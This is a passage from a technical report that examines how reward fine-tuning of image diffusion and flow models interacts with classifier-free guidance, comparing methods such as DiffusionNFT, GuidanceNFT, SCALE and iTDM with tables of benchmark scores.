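| HPSv2.1 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Several rewards | 85.8 | 85.7 | 3.87 | 3.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

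The larger penalty improved prompt alignment under two of the rewards and made little difference under the other two. It lowered both quality scores under all four. Under three of the rewards, MANIQA returned to 0.35, the unguided base's score. This is expected, because a penalty towards an unguided reference preserves the reference's weaknesses along with its strengths.

These tests don't include the OCR reward, so they can't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the fall to 0.035 on GenEval. It probably would have prevented some of it, since an extremely strong penalty would keep the model at its starting score of 0.283. But the penalty only pulls the model toward that starting point, so any improvement from there to the guided base's 0.636 would have to come from the reward.

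Zheng, Wang and colleagues propose adding the missing direction to the loss instead. Their conditional contrast regularization adds noise to the tuned model's prediction of the clean image, then runs the frozen base model on the result with and without the prompt. The difference between the base model's two predictions of the clean image gives a guidance direction, and the loss nudges the tuned model's prediction along it. Training therefore requires the frozen model's null branch, but sampling still uses only the tuned conditional branch.

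With this term, DeQA was between 4.33 and 4.46 under all four rewards, above even the guided base. The training reward rose under GenEval and fell slightly under the other three. The results support the idea that the base model's null branch contains information worth keeping. However, a sharpness score based on differences between neighbouring pixels reached 2,063 with several rewards, compared with 1,279 for the guided base. Harsh contrast can raise this score just as real detail can, so the increase may not mean better images. The test also does not measure colour saturation directly.

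### A better single branch to start from

The model would have less to relearn during reward training if its conditional branch already produced images as good as guided ones. Several methods achieve this before reward training begins. The resulting model needs one evaluation per step and can serve as both the starting point for reward training and the reference for the divergence penalty.

One is guidance distillation, the approach behind FLUX.1-dev. Guidance-free training reaches a similar result without a separate teacher network. It starts from the guidance formula, solved for the conditional prediction:

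v_cond = (1/w) v_g + (1 − 1/w) v_null

The network learns to output the guided prediction v_g directly. Training mixes the network's output with the null prediction, using weights 1/w and 1 − 1/w, where w is the guidance scale. It fits this mixture to the ordinary velocity target, with no gradient through the null prediction. The mixture fits the data only when the output equals v_g. For example, with v_null = 2, v_cond = 3 and w = 4.5, the output must be 6.5, since 6.5/4.5 + 2 × 3.5/4.5 = 3.

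Condition contrastive alignment uses a contrastive loss to pursue the same target for autoregressive models, which generate images as sequences of tokens. All three methods aim to reproduce guidance, so they inherit its distortions. *SCALE* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a second contrast to try to go beyond guidance, between the model's predictions for real images and for images it generated itself. It extrapolates away from the generated images, as guidance extrapolates away from the null branch. Early generated images can be very poor, so it replaces only about 20% of the patches in a real image with generated ones.

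Hur and colleagues compared these approaches on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the guidance strength set to the usual 7.5. SCALE has an extra setting, α, and lower values strengthen its second contrast. All models in this table sample with a single evaluation per step.

| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no guidance | 18.90 | 0.187 | −1.30 | 22.47 |
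| Guidance distillation | 20.56 | 0.252 | 0.06 | 15.12 |
| Guidance-free training | 20.50 | 0.248 | 0.02 | 12.50 |
| SCALE, α = 0.8 | 20.58 | 0.253 | 0.18 | 12.83 |
| SCALE, α = 0.25 | 20.73 | 0.261 | 0.30 | 16.52 |

The gap between the unguided base and any of the alternatives is much larger than the gaps among the alternatives, so replacing the weak starting point matters more than which alternative replaces it. Each training step also takes only slightly longer than in ordinary guidance-compatible training, by 6% with guidance-free training and 12% with distillation or SCALE.

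Hur and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected images. Without guidance, DPO barely improved the base model. SCALE alone matched guidance-free training followed by DPO, and adding DPO to SCALE improved it further. So preference training doesn't always replace guidance. The online methods may do better because they keep generating and scoring new images as the model improves, but Hur and colleagues did not test that explanation.

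They leave training methods beyond DPO, including the reinforcement learning methods discussed here, to future work. In principle, a better single branch would keep the regularisation argument's advantage and remove its main weakness, because the penalty would hold the sampled model close to a strong reference. The OCR experiment would be a good test. If the collapse on GenEval came mostly from the weak reference, starting from a distilled model and training with a substantial penalty should avoid most of it.

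Such a model wouldn't suit DiffusionNFT, however. Its prediction imitates a guided velocity, which generally differs from the rollout velocity, so DiffusionNFT's formula no longer holds even though there is only one branch. Liu and colleagues saw this effect on an ImageNet model with built-in guidance, where standard DiffusionNFT raised the reward for a while and then lost much of the gain. Flow-GRPO's updates don't require the two velocities to match, because they use the probabilities of the steps the sampler took.

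## Adding guidance after training without it

After a developer tunes a model at w = 1, users can still turn guidance on. The divergence penalty limited how far the unguided generator moved from the unguided base, so it gives much weaker assurance about guided images. In published tests, adding guidance after training sometimes improved the tuned model and sometimes removed most of the skill it had gained from training.

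### From a limit at w = 1 to a higher scale

Suppose the penalty kept the length of the conditional shift d_c at or below δ. By the algebra of the two branches, the guided per-step divergence at an evaluation scale of 4 can then be 16 times the limit if the null branch is frozen, and 49 times if the null branch has moved by up to δ in the opposite direction. The 49-times figure holds only if the null branch's shift d_n is also bounded, and a penalty at w = 1 doesn't measure d_n.

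The penalty also limited d_c only at the noisy images that unguided rollouts passed through. A guided sampler passes through different images, where the tuned network may have moved further.

The target densities give the same warning in terms of β. If training reached its optimum and the null branch stayed fixed, guidance at evaluation scale u aims at

p(x|c)^u p(x)^(1−u) exp(u r(x)/β)

This is the guided base reweighted by the reward with coefficient β/u. A model trained with β = 0.04 and sampled at u = 4 therefore has the same target as a model trained from the guided base with β = 0.01, so the user has weakened the developer's divergence penalty by a factor of four without retraining.

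### A case where guidance helped

In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2025) tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward with a divergence penalty. Their training sampler adds enough noise early to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. They proved that the optimum under this penalty is then exactly the base model reweighted by the reward, even if users later sample without added noise.

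That proof covers only the conditional model. Separately, they tested combining the tuned conditional model with an unconditional model at weights 0, 1 and 4 in Ho and Salimans's convention (w = 1, 2 and 5 here). They call this "not principled as only the conditional model is fine-tuned", and add that it is generally unclear what distribution guided models sample from anyway.

The table compares their most strongly rewarded run with the base model and with DRaFT-1, a method that follows the reward's gradient and has no penalty. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with the DreamSim network.

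| Model | w | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | −0.920 | 28.32 | 56.53 |
| Base | 2 | −0.123 | 31.83 | 42.59 |
| Base | 5 | 0.209 | 32.83 | 32.05 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1 | 0.778 | 31.65 | 37.24 |
| Adjoint Matching | 2 | 0.985 | 33.10 | 28.86 |
| Adjoint Matching | 5 | 1.007 | 33.48 | 23.48 |
| DRaFT-1, 4,000 steps | 1 | 1.251 | 30.95 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-1, 4,000 steps | 2 | 1.296 | 32.30 | 21.54 |
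| DRaFT-1, 4,000 steps | 5 | 1.172 | 32.20 | 18.45 |

With Adjoint Matching, guidance improved prompt agreement and reduced diversity, as it does for an untuned model. The trained reward also rose, but nearly all of the gain came by w = 2. Raising w from 2 to 5 added only 0.02, which is within measurement error, and reduced diversity by another 5 points. A run with a weaker reward gained more from guidance, rising from 0.454 at w = 1 to 0.852 at w = 5.

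Guidance also brought the tuned and base models' scores closer together. The gap in ImageReward shrank from 1.70 at w = 1 to 0.80 at w = 5, and the gap in diversity from 19 points to 9. Models with similar average scores can still generate very different images, so this doesn't rule out a growing divergence.

At w = 5, DRaFT-1's reward fell below its unguided value. The missing penalty is a plausible reason, because a larger conditional shift gives guidance more to amplify. But the two methods also differ in their training algorithm and noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty.

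### Cases where guidance lowered the reward

In the GuidanceNFT paper, Liu and colleagues also took the three SD3.5-M models they had tuned at w = 1 and sampled them at w = 4. Each model scored lower on the reward it was trained on.

| Training reward | Trained reward, w = 1 | Trained reward, w = 4 | GenEval, w = 4 | OCR accuracy, w = 4 | ImageReward, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.820 |
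| GenEval | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.148 |
| OCR | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.265 | 0.235 | −0.919 |
| Three learned scores | 1.519 | 1.495 | 0.701 | 0.579 | 1.414 |

The trained rewards in the GenEval row include partial credit, so they are higher than the strict GenEval score. The two OCR results at w = 4 (0.192 and 0.235) come from separate sets of generated images.

When sampled with guidance at w = 4, both tuned models do worse than the base model at the same setting on the tasks they were trained for. The model tuned for text rendering gets less than half the base model's OCR accuracy, and the model tuned on GenEval scores below the base model on GenEval.

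Guidance restored some of what narrow training had removed. The OCR model's GenEval score rose from 0.035 to 0.265, so more of the requested objects appeared, but its text became hard to read. The GenEval model got better at text but worse at colour. At w = 4 it passed 87% of prompts for a single object but only 22% of those that assign colours to two objects. In the examples Liu and colleagues selected, guidance darkened this model's images and obscured detail.

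The model trained on three learned scores lost very little. Its PickScore fell from 23.51 to 22.99 while CLIPScore rose slightly, and it still beat the guided base on all three tests in the table. A broad reward may leave the model better suited to guidance, since training doesn't improve one skill at the expense of the rest of the picture. That would also help explain the good result with Adjoint Matching, whose reward was a general preference score. But Adjoint Matching also differed in other ways, including a different base model and an unconditional model that training did not change.

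### Amplification on its own

The amplified conditional shift and a change in the null branch could each explain the drops. A toy experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the two effects, because its null prediction comes from a different network that training does not change.

The data lie on a tree-shaped figure in two dimensions. One network learned a single class of points, and a smaller network learned both classes together and serves as the null branch. The reward is high near certain branches of the tree. Liu and colleagues tuned the first network for ten updates without guidance, then sampled it with and without guidance at w = 3. They counted a sample as on the tree if it was within 0.02 of the figure.

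| Model | Average reward | Samples on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no guidance | 0.755 | 84.8% |
| Base, w = 3 | 0.721 | 94.6% |
| Tuned, no guidance | 0.956 | 80.5% |
| Tuned, w = 3 | 0.985 | 71.5% |

Guidance moved samples onto the tree before tuning but pushed them off it at the same scale afterwards. The difference between the two networks now included the learned preference for certain branches as well as the difference between the classes, and guidance exaggerated both, so samples overshot.

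The toy reward still rose, unlike the rewards on SD3.5-M. It depends only on the distance to the rewarded branches, so a point just beside a branch scores almost as well as a point on it. Text recognition tolerates small errors less well, since letters that are slightly wrong in every stroke may be unreadable. The same overshoot could therefore raise the toy reward but sharply lower a text-recognition reward.

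### Damage to the null branch

Training without guidance can still change the null prediction, because it shares weights with the conditional prediction. Liu and colleagues trained their SD3.5-M models without the occasional empty prompts used in pretraining, so nothing in the data kept the null prediction from changing.

A changed null branch isn't always harmful. If it shifts exactly as the conditional branch does (d_n = d_c), the guided velocity shifts by only d_c. Restoring the original null branch would increase that shift to 4 d_c at u = 4. If the null branch shifts in an unrelated or opposite direction, restoring it removes an error that guidance multiplies by three at u = 4.

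*Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of harm. It studies models fine-tuned to accept new inputs, such as a camera position or a reference image. With no input, these models generated much worse images than their base models. Fine-tuning had usually trained the null branch on only 5–20% of the examples, from a narrow dataset.

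The remedy needs no training. The sampler takes the conditional prediction from the fine-tuned model and the null prediction from the base model. For Zero-1-to-3, which generates new views of an object, this reduced the perceptual error from 0.182 to 0.163. For Versatile Diffusion, which generates variations of an image, it improved FID from 8.38 to 6.68. The null prediction can also come from a model other than the one that was fine-tuned. Taking it from PixArt-α, which has a different architecture, improved Versatile Diffusion's FID further, to 6.29.

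Those developers trained the null branch badly, whereas reward training at w = 1 doesn't train it at all, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Liu and colleagues also substituted the base model's null branch in their reward-tuned models. On SD3.5-M, guidance at w = 4 had lowered the partial-credit GenEval reward by 0.232 on paired prompts, and the substitution recovered 0.142 of that, or 61%. For the three learned scores, it recovered the whole loss of about 0.02. The null branch in these runs had evidently not shifted to match the conditional one. The remaining loss on GenEval must come from something else, such as the amplified conditional shift or noisy images that training never covered. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison for the OCR model, which had by far the largest drop.

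Liu and colleagues emphasise a less favourable test on SiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model that takes class labels. They tuned it on PickScore at w = 1 and evaluated it at w = 1.5. After 400 updates, restoring the pretrained null branch raised PickScore only from 18.27 to 18.46, far below the peak of 20.48 at update 200. They conclude that preserving the null branch is not enough to sustain the gains from training.

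That conclusion is correct, but the test says little about guidance, because the unguided model declined as well:

| PickScore, SiT-XL/2 | Pretrained | Update 100 | Update 200 | Update 300 | Update 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 18.85 | 19.39 | 20.16 | 19.01 | 18.32 |
| w = 1.5 | 19.29 | 19.81 | 20.48 | 19.09 | 18.27 |
| Gain from guidance | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

By update 400, training itself had failed, and no null branch could fix that. Guidance accounted for only 0.04 of the loss, and the restored null branch more than offset this with a gain of 0.19. The last row is more informative about late guidance, whose benefit mostly survived the first 200 updates and then disappeared as the model deteriorated.

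To guide a reward-tuned model, one can first try using the base model for the null branch. With LoRA training, this takes no extra network evaluations because the sampler just switches off the LoRA weights for the empty prompt.

### Matching at one scale and drifting at others

The reverse problem arises when training uses guidance and someone later changes the scale. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, from July 2026, measured this in a video model. The teacher received a person's pose for every frame, while the student received it for only four frames and learned to match the teacher's guided velocity at w = 5. The table gives FVD, the video counterpart of FID (lower is better).

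| Training loss | w = 5 (training scale) | w = 3 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the guided velocity | 67 | 134 | 508 |
| Match the conditional branch and the difference between branches | 59 | 56 | 61 |
| Match each branch separately | 54 | 57 | 71 |

The student trained on the guided velocity looked nearly as good as the others at w = 5. Other scales exposed the hidden errors in its two branches. Both remedies stop such errors from cancelling by applying the loss before guidance combines the branches. If e_c and e_n are the student's errors in the conditional and null branches, the first remedy minimises

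‖e_c‖² + λ ‖e_c − e_n‖²

with λ = 1 in these runs. The second minimises w²‖e_c‖² + (w − 1)²‖e_n‖², which weights the squared errors by 25 and 16 at w = 5. Either loss is zero only if both branches are correct.

The cancellation did not appear in every setting. When an SD3.5-M student learned text rendering from a teacher that used the same empty prompt, the errors in both branches fell together, even with the plain guided loss. The student's OCR score dropped from 94.1% at the training scale of 4.5 to 73.9% at w = 1, but it had learned this dependence on guidance from the teacher, whose score dropped from 94.1% to 75.2%.

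In the video case, the teacher's null branch still received the full pose sequence, which the student had no access to. The student couldn't reproduce that null prediction, so training reduced the conditional error, while the guided loss allowed the null error to offset it.

A guided divergence penalty in reward training resembles the text-rendering case because the tuned and frozen models receive the same empty prompt, so large hidden shifts are less likely than we would expect from the video numbers. But the reward also affects both branches, and the distillation experiments don't include this effect.

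The study also shows that late guidance is not always risky. With λ = 0, the first remedy trains only the conditional branch, and the resulting student reached an FVD of 60 when sampled at w = 5, about the same as with λ = 1. Its conditional branch learned to imitate a teacher that already worked well with guidance, whereas a reward provides no such target.

### Guidance between the tuned and base models

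Another kind of guidance extrapolates from the base model to the tuned one, with the same prompt for both. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, combine the two velocities as

v = v_base + s (v_tuned − v_base)

This report writes the weight as s instead of the paper's w to distinguish it from the classifier-free guidance scale. The sampler follows the base model at s = 0 and the tuned model at s = 1. Above 1, it moves past the tuned model in the direction of training. The formula doesn't use a null branch. At any given noisy image, the sampler's shift from the base model is exactly s times the tuned model's shift, and its per-step divergence from the base is s² times the tuned model's.

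If the tuned model has reached its optimum, the corresponding target density is

p_base(x)^(1−s) p_tuned(x)^s ∝ p_base(x) exp(s r(x)/β)

So s has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient to β/s. With s = 2, a model trained at β = 0.04 behaves like one trained at 0.02, and with s = 0.5 it behaves like one trained at 0.08. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where reward tuning moved the unguided density by 0.50 nats, s = 2 would move it by 2 nats and s = 0.5 by 0.125.

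Jin and colleagues checked the prediction on a one-dimensional model with 70% of its samples in a cluster around −2.5 and 30% in a cluster around 2.5. The reward was 0.1x, and they trained with β = 0.3. The formula predicts that the right-hand cluster's share is about 70% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 2. Their sampled distributions closely matched the predicted curves at several weights. This is an easy case, because a linear reward moves each cluster without changing its width, and a guided sampler has no error for two Gaussians of equal variance. For images, the sampler's output differs from the target density, as it does with classifier-free guidance.

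Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use the same formula with a model tuned by DPO. They train it lightly, with an effective learning rate about a twentieth of the usual one, and rely on s for the rest of the movement. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to version 1.5, their images beat the base model's in 70.3% of comparisons, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts, compared with 65.2% for a published DPO model.

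They also measured where extrapolation stops working. For models trained for between 300 and 2,000 steps, scores rose until s was about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained more briefly. Large weights made images less natural and eventually chaotic. The weight multiplies the distance that training has already moved the model from the base, so a weight of 6 is safe here partly because that distance is so small. The same weight could wreck a model after long reward training.

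The two kinds of guidance can also work together. If the sampler takes its null prediction from the base model and applies both weights, the velocity is

v_null + w (v_cond − v_null) + s w d_c

where v_null and v_cond are the base model's predictions. Setting s = 1/w leaves the guided base velocity plus a single d_c, which removes the amplification and returns the penalty coefficient from β/w to β. At w = 4, that means s = 0.25. The sampler then needs three network evaluations per step instead of two. The approach also relies on d_c remaining sensible along guided paths, and training at w = 1 never checked that.

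## Training the guided sampler itself

If people will use a tuned model with guidance, a developer can train it with guidance too. The reward then scores the kind of image users will see, and training starts from the guided sampler, which is stronger than the unguided one. Flow-GRPO can already do this, because it works with the probabilities of the steps the sampler took. Training with guidance is harder for DiffusionNFT and other forward-process methods, which add noise to finished images and learn from the result. Their losses assume that the model's prediction equals the rollout velocity, and guidance breaks that assumption. Two papers from late 2026 fix this by training a second network to estimate the rollout velocity.

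The GuidanceNFT paper shows the possible benefit on tree-shaped toy data. When Liu and colleagues trained the two networks together through their guided velocity, 90.7% of samples stayed on the tree, compared with 71.5% when they added guidance after unguided training. Joint training also gave a slightly higher average reward, 0.996.

### Why guided rollouts break the loss

In DiffusionNFT's loss for a rollout with velocity u, let v_mid be the point halfway between the implicit positive and negative policies. In the standard version, v_mid is simply v_old. With b = 1 and d = v_θ − v_old for the change that training makes, the loss is

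L = E[ r ‖v_mid + d − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_mid − d − u‖² ]

At a given noisy image, let α be the average r of the rollouts that could have led to it (the earlier formula called this h). Let v_high and v_low be the average velocities of those rollouts, weighted by r and by 1 − r. The rollout velocity is then

v_roll = α v_high + (1 − α) v_low

and the change that minimises the loss is

d = α (v_high − v_mid) + (1 − α)(v_mid − v_low)

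If v_mid equals v_roll, this simplifies to Δ = 2α(1 − α)(v_high − v_low), which points from the low-reward rollouts to the high-reward ones, as intended. If v_mid is off by an error e, so that v_mid = v_roll + e, the result is

d = Δ + (1 − 2α) e

The extra term is zero only where α = ½. In the standard loss, it moves the prediction further from the rollout velocity where most rollouts were poor and closer to it where most were good.

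The earlier pixel has v_null = 2 and v_cond = 3, so its guided velocity at w = 4 is 6. Suppose the rollout velocity is 5 and v_high exceeds v_low by 0.8.

| Velocity used as the midpoint | Error e | Change d at α = 0.25 | Change d at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout velocity, 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional velocity, 3 | −2 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Guided velocity, 6 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The correct update is 0.3 in both cases. Each wrong midpoint reverses the update in one case and greatly exaggerates it in the other.

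The noisy images along a guided path have a different distribution from the one produced by adding noise to the finished images, so the guided velocity is not the right midpoint, even though the sampler follows it. Liu and colleagues give an exact example with w = 2, in which the conditional density is a Gaussian with variance 1 and the null density has variance 4, both centred on zero. At t = 0.75, the images on the sampler's path have variance 0.48, while the finished images with noise added back have variance 0.58. For a noisy value x, the conditional velocity is 0.80x, the rollout velocity 1.19x and the guided velocity 1.91x, so neither available prediction matches the rollout velocity, and in this case the guided one is further off.

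They also measured the error on the tree data at w = 4, where they could calculate the rollout velocity almost exactly. The extra term was 2.4 times as large as Δ with the conditional velocity as the midpoint, and 3.6 times with the guided velocity. They then added the resulting changes directly to the sampler over ten rounds, without training a network, which could have introduced other errors. Nearly all samples still reached the rewarded branches, but they covered much less of them, which tracking only the reward would not have revealed. The effective number of occupied grid cells was 73 with the correct midpoint, 40 with the guided velocity and 8 with the conditional velocity.

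### The collapse at w = 4

On SD3.5-M, the same error destroyed the reward itself. Liu and colleagues trained three models on GenEval with five-step guided rollouts at w = 4. All three runs updated the conditional branch and differed only in the midpoint. The gap in the table is the mean squared difference between the midpoint and a separate estimate of the rollout velocity, measured at a middle noise level.

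| Midpoint | Reward, first ten updates | Reward, last ten of 100 updates | Gap at update 50 | Gap at update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional velocity (standard DiffusionNFT) | 0.325 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 0.219 |
| Guided velocity | 0.309 | 0.019 | 5.43 | 148 |
| Estimated rollout velocity (GuidanceNFT) | 0.320 | 0.498 | about 0.008 | about 0.008 |

The more obvious correction was worse than no correction, since the ten-update average fell below 0.1 at update 97 with the conditional velocity and at update 41 with the guided velocity.

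The growing gaps suggest that the error in each round makes the next round's error larger. In the pixel example with α = 0.25, the conditional velocity starts 2 below the rollout velocity, and the extra term lowers it by another 1. If the rollouts stayed the same, the next round would start with a larger error. In practice the rollouts change too, so this example doesn't predict how fast the collapse happens.

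### How GuidanceNFT estimates the missing velocity

GuidanceNFT trains an auxiliary network v_φ on the guided rollouts with the ordinary pretraining loss, ignoring the rewards. The prediction with the lowest error is the average velocity at each noisy image, which is exactly v_roll. Each round has four steps:

1. Freeze the current model and generate rollouts with guidance.
2. Score the rollouts and convert the rewards to r.
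3. Add noise to the rollouts and update v_φ to predict their velocities.
4. Freeze v_φ and update the main model, with v_φ as the midpoint.

The change d is still measured from v_old, so the target is v_old + Δ. Any remaining error in v_φ is multiplied by 1 − 2α in the update. The auxiliary network is not needed at deployment.

On SD3.5-M, the update still doesn't match the sampler. The method calculates Δ from guided rollouts but applies it to the conditional branch, and guidance then multiplies the change by w. At w = 4, the guided velocity would move by 4Δ if the null branch were frozen, which is the right direction but a larger step than the derived Δ. Because the two branches share weights, the update also moves the null branch, which changes the guided velocity again.

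Liu and colleagues compared GuidanceNFT, trained and tested at w = 4, with standard DiffusionNFT after 200 updates on each of three rewards.

| SD3.5-M | Trained reward, DiffusionNFT at w = 1 | Trained reward, GuidanceNFT | GenEval | OCR accuracy | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, w = 4 | | | 0.636 | 0.532 | 22.38 | 0.276 | 0.820 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 0.900 | 0.914 | 0.877 | 0.674 | 21.83 | 0.250 | 0.682 |
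| Tuned on OCR | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.974 | 21.83 | 0.256 | 0.425 |
| Tuned on three learned scores | 1.519 | 1.528 | 0.630 | 0.692 | 23.24 | 0.332 | 1.448 |

The last five columns are for GuidanceNFT and the guided base. GuidanceNFT and unguided DiffusionNFT score almost the same on the rewards they were trained on, so the case for GuidanceNFT depends on the other scores. When trained on the OCR reward, GuidanceNFT has an ImageReward score of 0.425, compared with −1.679 for unguided DiffusionNFT. When tuned on GenEval, it passes 74% of the prompts that assign colours to two objects, compared with 22% for a model trained without guidance and given it later.

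But both models tuned on a narrow reward are still worse than the guided base on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. Although GuidanceNFT corrects the direction of the update, even a correct update towards a narrow reward can damage the model's other abilities.

With the three learned scores, GuidanceNFT mostly loses its advantage over simpler methods. On a separate set of prompts, its combined score was 0.002 lower than unguided DiffusionNFT's, and 0.005 lower than that of the same DiffusionNFT model sampled at w = 4 with the base model's null branch. Both differences are tiny compared with the variation between prompts. But on GenEval, GuidanceNFT's partial-credit score was 0.104 higher than with the substituted null branch. Guided training therefore seems most useful when the reward is narrow.

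### The reward baseline

Yihong Luo's *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, from November 2026, finds the same problem by a different route. Its method, iTDM, starts from a loss that several forward-process methods share:

(R − B) ‖v_θ − u‖²

Here R is the reward and B is a baseline, usually the average reward for the prompt. The loss pulls the prediction towards the velocities of above-average images and pushes it away from those of below-average ones. DiffusionNFT, DGPO and advantage weighted matching (AWM) use versions of this loss with different weights and penalties.

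In ordinary policy-gradient methods, subtracting a baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average. Here the baseline contributes

−2B (v_θ − v_roll)

to the average gradient with respect to the prediction. This is zero only if the policy's velocity v_θ equals the rollout velocity. Otherwise, gradient descent moves the prediction away from the rollout velocity, by an amount proportional to the baseline. If v_θ = 3, v_roll = 5 and B = 0.6, the baseline contributes a push of −2.4. Guided rollouts keep the two velocities apart throughout training.

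Luo describes a second drift in the opposite direction. If m is the average reward of the rollouts that could have led to a noisy image, the rewards contribute 2m(v_θ − v_roll) to the gradient, which pulls the prediction towards the rollouts. This makes the model copy the blur and other faults of images generated in few steps. DGPO, introduced in *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025), reduces the same copying by not training at the lowest noise levels. Without that restriction, OCR accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, but image quality became much worse.

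The two drifts partly cancel. Together they contribute 2(m − B)(v_θ − v_roll), and when B is the true mean reward, m − B averages to zero over all the noisy images for a prompt. The damage comes from individual noisy images where m is above or below that mean. If r is the reward and B is ½, the resulting push is (1 − 2α)e, the same error term as in GuidanceNFT. Both papers describe the same bias, so the baseline isn't a separate source of error on top of the wrong midpoint.

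### iTDM's gradient and penalty

Luo's derivation considers an infinitely small denoising step and asks how the model should change it to match the rollout distribution reweighted by exp(m). With the divergence penalty added, the gradient is

g = 2 E[ R Jᵀ (v_roll − u) ] + β ∇_θ E[ ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ]

J is the derivative of the network's prediction with respect to its weights, and v_ref is the velocity of the frozen pretrained model. The reward term uses v_roll − u instead of the older loss's v_θ − u. Because v_roll − u averages to zero at any noisy image, subtracting a baseline from R no longer changes the average gradient. As in GuidanceNFT, an auxiliary network estimates v_roll, here with a small set of LoRA weights.

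If r is the reward and both estimates are exact, the reward term pushes the prediction by Δ, the same direction as in GuidanceNFT. The methods differ in what stops the movement. GuidanceNFT's loss has a target, v_old + Δ, in each round. iTDM's reward term has no target and keeps pushing as long as high- and low-reward rollouts differ. The penalty determines where it stops:

v* = v_ref − t/(β(1 − t)) ∇m

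This velocity corresponds to the reference density multiplied by exp(m/β), separately at each noise level. This tilted density resembles the standard reward-tuned optimum, but m averages the rewards before exponentiating. As with guidance, tilting each noise level separately doesn't generally give the noisy versions of a single distribution of finished images. The formula also treats m as fixed, although new rollouts change it during training.

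### Results with and without guidance

Luo trained and tested SD3.5-M at w = 4.5 and at w = 1, with three separate rewards. Every method used the same penalty strength.

| Method | GenEval, w = 4.5 | GenEval, w = 1 | OCR, w = 4.5 | OCR, w = 1 | PickScore, w = 4.5 | PickScore, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 21.72 | 19.82 |
| AWM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 22.80 | 23.94 |
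| DiffusionNFT | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 22.75 | 23.89 |
| DGPO | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 22.37 | 23.85 |
| iTDM | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 24.08 | 24.06 |

Guidance hurt the other three methods most on OCR and PickScore, while iTDM reached almost the same trained score at both scales. iTDM is therefore useful for judging guided training, because the algorithm and the trained score are nearly constant. The next table shows iTDM's scores on DrawBench prompts, which weren't used in training.

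| Model | HPSv2.1, w = 4.5 | HPSv2.1, w = 1 | ImageReward, w = 4.5 | ImageReward, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.279 | 0.204 | 0.85 | −0.58 |
| iTDM tuned on GenEval | 0.282 | 0.247 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| iTDM tuned on OCR | 0.280 | 0.183 | 0.80 | −1.15 |
| iTDM tuned on PickScore | 0.327 | 0.319 | 1.46 | 1.33 |

With the OCR reward, the guided model roughly matches the guided base's quality, while the unguided model falls below even the unguided base. With PickScore, guidance makes little difference. GuidanceNFT also showed that guided training matters most for rewards that measure only a small part of what people want.

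A broad reward also worked well without guidance on a larger model. Luo tuned the 5.6-billion-parameter FLUX.3 Klein Base at w = 1 on HPSv3++, a human-preference score. The tuned model scored 10.92, compared with 8.52 for the base model at its usual guidance scale of 3.5. But its CLIPScore was 26.18, below the guided base's 28.28, so tuning may not have fully recovered the prompt agreement that guidance provides.

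Luo also ran a test in which all the rollouts came from the frozen base at w = 4.5, so they couldn't become more like the tuned model. DiffusionNFT fell below the base, to 0.52 on GenEval and 0.53 on OCR, while iTDM reached 0.87 and 0.92. DGPO also improved, to 0.78 and 0.87, so a velocity mismatch doesn't always cause collapse.

Results for the older methods vary widely between papers. Zhu and colleagues trained AWM with guidance and got an OCR accuracy of 0.96 and an HPSv2.1 score of 0.283, compared with 0.75 and 0.248 in Luo's tests, though Zhu's team noticed over-saturated images. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* reports an OCR accuracy of 0.96 and good image quality for DGPO, and its scores for the base model match those of the guided base model. These results suggest that the severity of the problem depends heavily on the training set-up, though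 they don't contradict the derivation. The older methods may be able to do better with guidance than Luo's figures show.

### Two meanings of "reference"

GuidanceNFT uses "reference" to mean the midpoint of the loss, which has to match the rollouts, while iTDM uses it to mean the pretrained velocity in the divergence penalty.

| | Reference for the divergence penalty | Reference for an unbiased update |
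|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps the tuned model close to a chosen model | Stops the velocity mismatch from distorting the update |
| Correct value | The developer's choice, guided or unguided | The rollout velocity |
| During training | Stays fixed | Changes with the rollouts |
| In GuidanceNFT | A frozen copy of the model | The auxiliary network v_φ |
| In iTDM | The pretrained velocity v_ref | The auxiliary network's estimate of v_roll |

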